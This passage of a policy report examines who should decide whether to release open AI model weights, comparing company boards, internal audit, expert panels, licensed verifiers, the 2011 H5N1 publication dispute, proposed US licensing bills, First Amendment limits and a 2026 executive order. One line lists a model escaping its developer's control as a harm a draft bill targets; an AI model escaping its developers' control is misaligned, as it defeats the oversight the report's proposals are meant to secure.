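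A stronger design would require the board's written approval before anyone could upload model weights. The chief executive should not be able to choose or remove board members alone, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group. The board would also need its own budget for tests and direct access to the people who run them. A slow or overcautious board could hold back useful models, so the company might set a deadline for decisions, but a missed deadline would not count as approval.

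The company should also keep a record of its release decisions that others can check. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document the options they considered and the reasons for their choices, publish much of this, and let auditors see sensitive details. If a safety committee recommended a three-month delay and the chief executive allowed two weeks, the board could see the disagreement in the record.

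Someone has to check whether the release procedure works. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett proposes a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team might find, for example, that testers had only three days to retrain the model before the release meeting, or that managers had left an alarming result out of the summary. It could also receive reports from whistleblowers, but it would not decide whether to publish a model.

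Anthropic's experience suggests that even a modest review can find problems. In 2024, the company reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the resulting risk minimal. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's new risk reports but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

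Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. An auditor also has no power to stop a release, so if the auditor finds that a review was inadequate, the board still has to intervene before the company publishes the weights.

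## Independent expert panels

A safety committee inside a company reviews its own employer's work. Setting up an independent panel would move some of the seven powers from the company to outside specialists. Specialists whose income doesn't depend on the release are freer than the company's managers to advise against it. A panel can also rewrite its tests within weeks when a new kind of model appears, while a legislature may take years to amend a law. And its members can have skills that a general regulator often lacks, such as knowing how to retrain a model as an attacker would.

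*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives an example of how quickly fixed rules can go out of date. Lawmakers had defined the most powerful models by features such as the computing power used to train them. Developers then found that further training after the main run could make a model much better at reasoning. Many of the legal thresholds would not have covered the resulting models, although those models were plainly at the frontier.

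### Early designs

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a review board for foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The Stanford researchers objected to each developer setting its release policy alone, because one company's unsafe release could harm everyone. However, their board would rule only on outside researchers' requests for access to a model, its code or its data, not on whether to publish weights.

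Under this design, a developer announces which models it is offering for study. A researcher sends the board a two- to three-page proposal that states the aims of the work, the access it needs, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks. At least three board members, one of whom represents the developer, review the proposal. The board recommends approval, rejection or delay, and the developer makes the final decision. The wider community can see if the developer departs from the recommendation.

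The board could therefore advise but not veto. It would also be harder to use for public releases, because it is best at judging one researcher with one purpose. A panel that reviews a public release has to consider everyone who might download the model, including the most dangerous plausible user. Liang and colleagues expected common standards to emerge from a series of concrete decisions, and a release panel could still build up precedents this way if it published its reasons for each model.

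Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. They wanted outside testers to be able to retrain a model before release, and technical experts, open-source communities, policymakers and civil society to write the release standards together. They did not propose a panel with a veto. The closest option they discussed is a company oversight board whose members are elected by randomly chosen citizens from a list of nominees. They noted that only regulation can force a developer to comply before a release, since liability takes effect afterwards. An outside panel would therefore need either a law or the developer's consent to block a release.

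In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed matching a model's openness to its demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. A riskier model might go only to verified researchers, or stay in a protected environment where people can experiment without seeing the weights. A model that nobody could release safely would stay private.

Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes set the danger thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and that developers apply them to their own models. This improves on Z.ai's green, yellow and red zones, where the developer also interprets the boundaries. But Özcan and colleagues name no outside body to assign a model to a tier, so the developer would still judge borderline cases unless an institute had to confirm the tier before release.

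### Independent verification organisations

Fathom, an American nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, wants governments to license private groups of experts, independent of the industry, to check AI developers. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes how these independent verification organisations would work. The government sets the outcomes it wants. Each organisation develops technical criteria for those outcomes and checks the models of companies that volunteer. A company that passes earns a seal of approval, and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. It loses the seal if its models stop meeting the standard.

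The government might require that no open-weight model give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer would then choose who verifies this. One verifier might watch novices attempt laboratory tasks with a retrained copy of the model, while another might rely on automated questions.

In Ball's version, a government commission licenses the verifiers and audits them periodically, and each verifier audits its developers once a year. Victims cannot sue a certified developer over its users' misuse of a model unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection could be especially attractive to companies that publish weights. Ball argues that they would otherwise be liable almost regardless of how careful they were, because they could always have protected a closed model better.

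A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's general conduct than a weight release, which could happen the day after an audit ends. A verifier would need to examine each planned release separately. Ball treats the handling of open weights as a problem the new system would have to solve, and suggests that open models could have their own standards.

Competition between verifiers is supposed to hold down costs and reward better testing methods. Fathom compares verifiers to Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that tested and certified products such as smoke alarms. The comparison supports private testing in general, but released model weights, unlike a wrongly approved smoke alarm, can't be recalled. The market for verifiers is also immature. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that speakers at a February 2026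 workshop said industry demand was still too weak and investors were hesitant.

The government can remove a bad verifier by revoking its licence. Fathom proposed this for negligence, and Ball gives the example of a verifier that ignores a developer's violations. Fathom has also praised a bill that would let the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. The Partnership on AI recommends regular competence checks, a complaints system and publishing disciplinary outcomes, which could expose a careless verifier before its work fails. A regulator could also give every verifier a model with a known dangerous ability and see which ones miss it.

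A more basic weakness of a voluntary system is that a developer can publish without a certificate. In June 2026, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* accepted that checks should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and that a competitive market better suits the voluntary part of the system. Someone must still act on a bad result. Fathom found that recent proposals from Congress and AI companies ranged from giving the government an advisory role to letting it block a model. Some would instead have officials seek a court order.

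### Ethics boards and the H5N1 papers

Research ethics boards show that a panel can hold authority over experts. In the United States, federally funded research on people generally needs a board's approval before it begins. A board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Members cannot vote on studies in which they have a conflict of interest. If the board refuses a study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. The institution's managers cannot approve the study themselves.

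Institutional review boards mainly protect study participants. Under U.S. federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Those effects are the main concern with open weights, so a release panel could use the boards' procedure but would need a different standard.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced a closer equivalent to a weight release decision in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

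The board could only advise, and the government passed its recommendation to the journals as a request. The journals held the papers back, but *Science* said its response would depend on a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. Officials had no workable system for doing this. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

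The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June. Fouchier had needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, so that government had a power of approval the American board lacked.

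The board had no veto, and its advice delayed publication for months only because the scientists were publishing through two journals that chose to cooperate. Its second vote mattered only because the details had stayed private after the first. An AI company can release weights without an intermediary by uploading them to its own website.

### How the designs compare

The table compares two proposals with the two precedents. It leaves out Seger et al. and Özcan et al., who recommend standards and tests but no single panel to make the decision.

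| | Review board (Liang and colleagues) | Verification organisation (Fathom) | US research ethics board | US biosecurity board, 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Members from universities, industry and civil society; no appointing body named | Government licenses verifiers; developer typically picks one | Research institution, or an outside board it uses | US government |
| Trigger | A researcher asks for access | Developer volunteers; compulsory for catastrophic risks | A planned study on people | Government refers a paper |
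| Access | Research proposal | Developer's information and the verifier's own tests | Study plan | Unpublished papers |
| Deadline | None set | None set | None in federal rules | None set |
| Power | Advice | Certification; power to stop a release lies elsewhere | Approval | Advice |
| Funding | Not specified | Typically the developer | Institution or study sponsor | Government |
| Conflict rules | Developer takes part in the review | Verifier loses its licence if it loses its independence | Members with a conflict cannot vote | Federal ethics rules |
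| Reasons | Public by default | Not specified | Written, to the researcher | Public |
| Appeal | Not specified | Not specified | Researcher can respond, but managers cannot overrule a refusal | None, though the government can ask again |

None of the four has a deadline. A release panel would need one, and a rule for what happens if the panel misses it.

### When the panel splits

Suppose a developer submits a model for open release, and a panel of seven has 30 days to review it. After testers retrain the model, it helps users solve some problems in growing viruses. Three members want to allow the release because the model cannot guide a beginner through the whole process. Three others want to block the release because the model could help a trained biologist fix a failed experiment. The last member wants another two-week test, and the panel is still divided on day 30.

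Experts can disagree because they are answering different questions. Özcan and colleagues describe two 2025 reports on AI and biological risk. The National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised biological design tools and found limited cause for immediate alarm. RAND, a research organisation, tested general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. Both agreed that an attacker still needed considerable expertise. A release standard should therefore specify whether the panel is judging a model's help to beginners, biologists, or both.

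The outcome on day 30 depends on the panel's rules. The last column below shows what would have happened if the undecided member had voted for release in time.

| Rule | Three for, three against, one undecided | Four for, three against |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| Veto needs four votes | Released | Released |
| Veto needs three votes | Stopped | Stopped |
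| Approval needs four votes | Withheld | Released |
| Approval needs five votes | Withheld | Withheld |

The same divided panel, with the same four-vote threshold, would release the model under a veto rule and withhold it under an approval rule. The default also gives people reasons to delay: the developer gains by handing over its records late if the model is released when the panel reaches no decision by the deadline, while members who oppose release gain by asking for more tests if the model is withheld. The panel could limit both tactics by starting the review period only when testers have everything they need, and by allowing one short extension for a named test. In this case, a two-week extension would let the last member vote on the evidence.

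Requiring more votes for approval makes a panel less likely to approve a dangerous model but more likely to refuse a safe one. Suppose all seven members vote, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a model. If approval takes four votes, the panel approves a dangerous model about 3% of the time and refuses a safe one equally often. If approval takes five, the chance of approving a dangerous model falls to about 0.5%, but the chance of refusing a safe one rises to about 15%. The stricter rule may still be better for biological risk, because the developer can resubmit a safe model. In practice the gain would be smaller, since members who rely on the same flawed test are likely to make the same mistake.

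### Delay, payment and the choice of experts

Critics can reasonably object that a review panel would delay releases. A 30-day review would add about a third to the leading open-weight model's three-month lag behind the best closed models. Users would wait longer for a useful model, and competitors not subject to the panel could publish first. Even expert panels can be slow. The H5N1 board took about six months to settle its advice on two papers, including the time before its first recommendation.

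In its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce* (2024), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, whose members came from universities, companies and nonprofits, generally favoured openness, with small delays in proportion to the risk. A panel could apply this by clearing a model within days if it adds little to what people can already download, and keeping the full review for models that might cross a danger threshold. The most capable models would still be delayed, but a mistake in releasing them would also do the most harm.

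Payment is a harder problem for verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers that certify them. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office revealed that its investigators had asked ethics boards to approve a fake study that would test an invented surgical gel on patients. Two boards rejected the study, but a commercial board approved it. An AI developer would likewise need only one verifier to agree.

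AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong. An insurer would have good reason to examine a model carefully before its release. But policies have limits, and an insurer that will pay at most $1 billion has little financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a much larger one.

Other sources of funding can also create conflicts of interest. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded an institute in 2026 to promote independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that its funders include philanthropists, a company that insures AI risks, and non-executive staff of AI companies. A safer arrangement for a release panel would be to charge every frontier developer a compulsory fee, pool the money, and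 have a public body assign the reviewers. Developers would still pay for the reviews, but they could not reward a lenient reviewer with more work.

Whoever chooses the experts can influence the result without paying them anything. After the H5N1 board reversed its position, Michael Osterholm, one of its members, complained that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce the reversal. Seger and colleagues warn that developers may prefer "friendly" assessors who share their view of the risks. Liang and colleagues wanted some developers on their board because it might otherwise lose touch with practice, but they thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers. A release panel could hear evidence from the developer without giving it a vote.

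The Working Group recommends a small group of specialists for questions about biological and similar weapons, where the evidence may be secret, and wider participation for questions such as bias and effects on society. Specialists have no more right than developers to decide how much risk the public should accept, so an elected government could set that limit in advance and ask the panel only whether a particular model exceeds it.

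## Government licensing in proposed US laws, and its constitutional limits

An outside panel can stop a release only if the developer consents or a law gives the panel that power. A licensing law would make it illegal to publish the weights of certain models without first getting a public authority's approval. The United States has no such law for AI, but in 2026 members of Congress put forward several proposals that would let the government stop a release. One of them would require government approval before release.

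### The case for public permission

A dangerous release mostly harms people outside the company. Economists call such harms externalities, and they are a standard reason for public control. A government is also more accountable to the people at risk than a company or a panel of specialists, because they can vote it out. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who helped write one of the proposals, argued that "no industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

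Only a government can compel a developer that refuses to cooperate. It can demand records, impose fines, seek court orders, and prosecute people who disobey them.

American law already requires permission for many hazardous products. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective, and it may not run a nuclear reactor without a licence. In both cases, suing after the harm would be a poor substitute for prior approval. The comparison suits open weights better than hosted models, which a developer can still fix or withdraw after release.

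A single licensing authority would also change the earlier calculation, in which ten companies, each with a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous model, had a 40% chance of releasing at least one. If one agency with the same error rate applied the same test to all ten models, it would probably be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, so the chance of a dangerous release would fall to roughly 5%. But if the agency wrongly concluded that a safe kind of model was dangerous, it would keep every model of that kind from the public.

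Critics of drug approval have long argued that officials lean towards refusal, because the public blames them for harmful products but rarely notices useful ones that never appeared. AI licensing would probably have the same bias. However, the danger of an open-weight model is harder to measure than the effects of a drug. A drug trial tests a fixed product on patients, whereas a model's danger depends on who downloads it and how they alter it.

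### From licensing to disclosure

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the first full case for regulating frontier models this way. The group included university and think tank researchers and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people are using it. And models can spread quickly, through theft or open publication, to people regulators cannot find.

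"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator able to enforce the standards. Licensing was the strongest form of enforcement it discussed, and it considered requiring a license to release a model or even to train one. It also warned that badly designed rules could slow innovation and that companies might capture the regulator.

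OpenAI openly supported licensing at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Congress did not act on the idea. In 2024, Senator Mitt Romney introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, but the session ended two weeks later. A 2025 Senate bill would have set up a federal testing programme first and given officials 360 days to recommend a permanent system. The programme's staff would have had to consider options as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) seemed likely to arise.

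California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state would have set this standard, but developers would have judged whether their own models met it, without needing an agency's approval before release. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer after harm occurred, or earlier if the threat was imminent.

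The bill's treatment of open weights was especially contentious. The developer had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies on other people's machines. It also had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not create an unreasonable risk. That duty passed to the person who modified the model only if they spent more than $10 million on further training. Removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less, so the original developer would have had to plan for it. Supporters could reply that nobody else was able to do so. Meta and other opponents warned that the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights at all.

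Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the next group of state bills as putting more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act.

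Disclosure laws leave the release decision with the developer, but they can make it harder to abandon a promise. Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The state could use this provision to penalise a company for publishing the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but only if the company had promised in its framework never to do so.

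### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic began promoting a set of policies called the Advanced AI Framework. The company wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. It defended this position in July, while its main rivals were signing the open letter against early restrictions.

Anthropic publishes no open weights, so critics suspected that its proposal would mostly burden other companies. On the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accused it of opposing a ban on open models while trying to ban "everything that makes them good". The complaint has some force, because a single test would affect some models more than others. If the government tested two models that could both plan attacks on corporate networks, the one with public weights might fail where the hosted one passed,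 because its developer could not block attackers from using it. That result would favour Anthropic commercially, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk, which a good safety rule should take into account.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could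 pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

If a court took "imminent" to mean that harm must be about to happen, the government could rarely stop the release of open weights, even though that would be its last chance to prevent the harm. A test before release can show that a model would help someone attack a water system, but it can't identify the attacker or the date. The attack might come a year later, from a person who has not yet heard of the model.

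AI safety advocates attacked the draft for other reasons too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it would be with no new law. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

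### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who does the testing and what happens before a release.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
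|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over a release | Government must approve it | Government can block it | Government can block it |

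Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Of the three proposals, only this one would set up a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. It would give the government a power of approval, while the other two would give it only a veto. It is therefore the safest of the three if the regulator fails to notice a dangerous release, and the most damaging if the regulator cannot keep up with harmless ones.

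The FRONTIER Act has changed since Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with four other members from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they took the original from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier. The July version went to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would have set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and put a new Under Secretary in charge of licensing the private verifiers, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, which contains no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model under that version, but developers would have less warning of what the government considered too dangerous.

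Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. That would help considerably with decisions about releasing weights, because the evaluators would know a model well long before anyone proposed publishing it.

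Government testing may also be practical because so few companies build frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five, and suggests that with so few companies to test, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. But the Institute warns that a testing requirement will be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

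The SAFE draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the lag measured in early December, an open-weight model as capable as today's best public closed model would appear in about three months, more than a year before the main standards applied. Only the emergency power would cover that period, and Jacobs describes it as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Lawyers could dispute the meaning of "immediate", much as they could dispute "imminent" in Anthropic's draft.

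Jacob Robinson, a critic of the SAFE draft, has objected that it would end the publication of open weights. Two provisions make this a reasonable worry. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a developer cannot monitor or correct a model running on someone else's computer. It would also let CAISI require companies to maintain specified levels of human oversight. No developer of open weights could comply if CAISI required oversight after release, but many open releases could continue if the requirement covered only the most capable models, or only use inside the developer's own laboratories. The outcome would depend largely on how officials wrote the standards, so a company could not know in advance whether its next model would qualify.

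All licensing laws must also deal with modified versions. Suppose the government approves an open-weight model, and an anonymous user then removes its safeguards and uploads the modified version. The July FRONTIER Act would have required frontier developers to publish a report before deploying a "substantially modified" model, but an anonymous user is unlikely to publish one. The regulator would do better to have testers make such changes before the release, and approve the model only if the altered versions were also acceptable. Separate approval would then make sense only for expensive changes by an identifiable company, which is close to how SB 1047 divided responsibility.

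The definition of a developer can also leave gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. A revenue test protects small firms from paperwork, but it is a poor guide to the danger of published weights, since a startup with few customers can upload a model that millions of people then use. The law may also be hard to enforce against a developer abroad, which may have no American staff or assets for a court to reach.

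None of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws, though earlier ones did. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but displaced state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping effect on state laws. If states remain free to set stronger rules, the voters of one large state could in practice decide for the whole country whether weights are released. A company can't publish weights on the open internet in Utah while keeping them out of California, so if a large state banned a release, a company that did business there might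 have to withhold the weights nationwide.

### Whether weights are speech

Any of these laws could be challenged under the First Amendment as a restriction on speech. The outcome would depend largely on how strictly a court examined the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny usually applies when a law regulates something other than the message and limits speech only as a side effect. It requires an important government interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and its purpose. If a law doesn't restrict speech, a rational basis for it is normally enough.

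Supporters of open weights rely on court cases about computer code. In the 1990s, US export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement violated the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Supporters argue that weights are also a publication by researchers, which other researchers study to learn how the model works. They also argue that banning models because of the answers they give restricts speech for its content, so a court should apply strict scrutiny.

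The Bernstein decision is a weak precedent, however. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before those judges could decide. The original panel had also cautioned that not all software is expressive.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, took the opposite view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). People write and read source code, but weights are a vast list of numbers that a training process produces and a computer executes. Even specialists cannot read them as they would read a program. Rozenshtein therefore sees weights as more functional than expressive.

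A court could also accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs as speech but upheld an order for a website to remove it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because it found that the order was aimed at what the program did.

The functional argument seems strongest for hacking. A model that breaks into a network on its own causes harm without persuading or informing anybody, so a rule against releasing it has little to do with ideas. The argument is harder to make for biological weapons, because the model may do harm by explaining to a person how to grow a virus, and an explanation is ordinarily speech. The government could answer that the First Amendment does not protect every kind of practical help with a crime. In 1997, for instance, an appeals court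 let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Still, a regulator would face less constitutional risk by measuring whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task than by listing subjects it may not discuss. Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule that blocked a model for the political opinions in its output.

### Prior restraint and the safeguards it requires

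A licence requirement creates a further problem because it applies before publication. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would damage national security.

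Courts generally prefer punishing unlawful speech after publication to blocking it in advance, which is called prior restraint. That preference makes less sense when publication could cause lasting and widespread harm. In 1979 the government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge temporarily blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. A judge may likewise accept a prior restraint on releasing model weights when the possible harm is catastrophic and permanent, but the restraint loses its purpose once someone else releases an equivalent model.

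In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court explained what a licensing scheme for speech must contain. Maryland required cinemas to get a censorship board's approval before showing any film. The Court struck down the procedure because an exhibitor whose film was refused could wait a long time for a judge to rule. It held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any restraint before the court's decision must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. Other rulings require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence simply because they dislike the applicant.

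A licensing law for weights could follow the same pattern. A developer might submit a model with its records, and the agency would have 30 days to test it against a published limit and either approve the release or ask a court to block it. The limit might be, for example, that a model must not give an untrained person substantial help in breaking into a corporate network. A judge could delay the release for a few more weeks while examining the evidence, in private if it included instructions for an attack. The government would then have to prove that the model exceeded the limit.

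This arrangement conflicts with two features that make licensing attractive. First, FDA approval requires the company to prove that its drug is safe, but under *Freedman* the government must prove that the speech is unprotected. Second, the safest rule for an irreversible release is to prohibit it until the agency approves it, but under *Freedman* a censor that doesn't respond can't keep blocking the speech. If weights are speech and these rules apply in full, Congress can't license their release in the same way the FDA approves drugs.

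The *Freedman* safeguards may not all apply to a licensing law for model weights. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme unrelated to the content of speech needs adequate standards and access to a court, but not every *Freedman* safeguard. If judges accept Rozenshtein's view of weights, or treat a licensing law as aimed only at what a model does, Congress would have much more freedom to put the burden of proof on developers. The dispute over whether weights are speech therefore affects who wins when the evidence is uncertain, as it often will be for a new model.

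Prompt court review would be sensible even if the Constitution did not require it, because a developer that waits a year for a court to overturn a wrongful refusal loses most of the benefit of winning.

### Dismissing the regulator

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. Under a 1914 law, the president may remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress set up many other agencies in a similar way. It could have done the same for an AI licensing commission, with members from both parties serving fixed terms.

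That design has become much less secure. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down limits that Congress had placed on the president's power to fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming any of the reasons the law permits. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect in September 2025, before ruling on the merits of *Trump v. Slaughter*, with three justices dissenting.

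A president who wanted American open models to spread could dismiss an AI licensing official who refused to approve one, and a president who disliked a company could dismiss an official for approving its model. Presidential control has a democratic justification, because voters can hold one elected person responsible for the decision. But they can do that only at the next election, and by then nobody could recall the released weights.

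The three proposals before Congress avoid the legal dispute by placing the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already dismiss at will. Congress would therefore need other ways to make the regulator independent, such as writing the danger threshold into the law, requiring published reasons for every decision, and protecting the career staff who run the tests. A president would also find it harder to replace the private verifiers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals than a government official, though the regulator could still withdraw the verifiers' licences.

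Federal judges, who hold office for life, could provide a stronger check. A developer would have a strong reason to sue over a politically motivated refusal, but nobody would have the same reason, or necessarily the legal right, to challenge a politically motivated approval. Congress could address this by letting state attorneys general challenge approvals and by requiring developers to wait a week or two after approval before uploading the weights.

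## How the US government has controlled releases without a licensing law

Congress has passed none of these bills, but the Trump administration has already reviewed frontier models before release, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to switch two of them off. It used voluntary agreements and export control law, which governs what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. The models it reviewed and restricted were hosted, not open-weight.

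### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

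The order lets the government take part in testing but not veto a release. It expressly rules out using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that a draft from May had allowed reviews of up to 90 days, and that some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI". The order's 30-day limit is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week or nothing at all. Because the tests measure hacking ability, a model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify for review.

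### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend against hackers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

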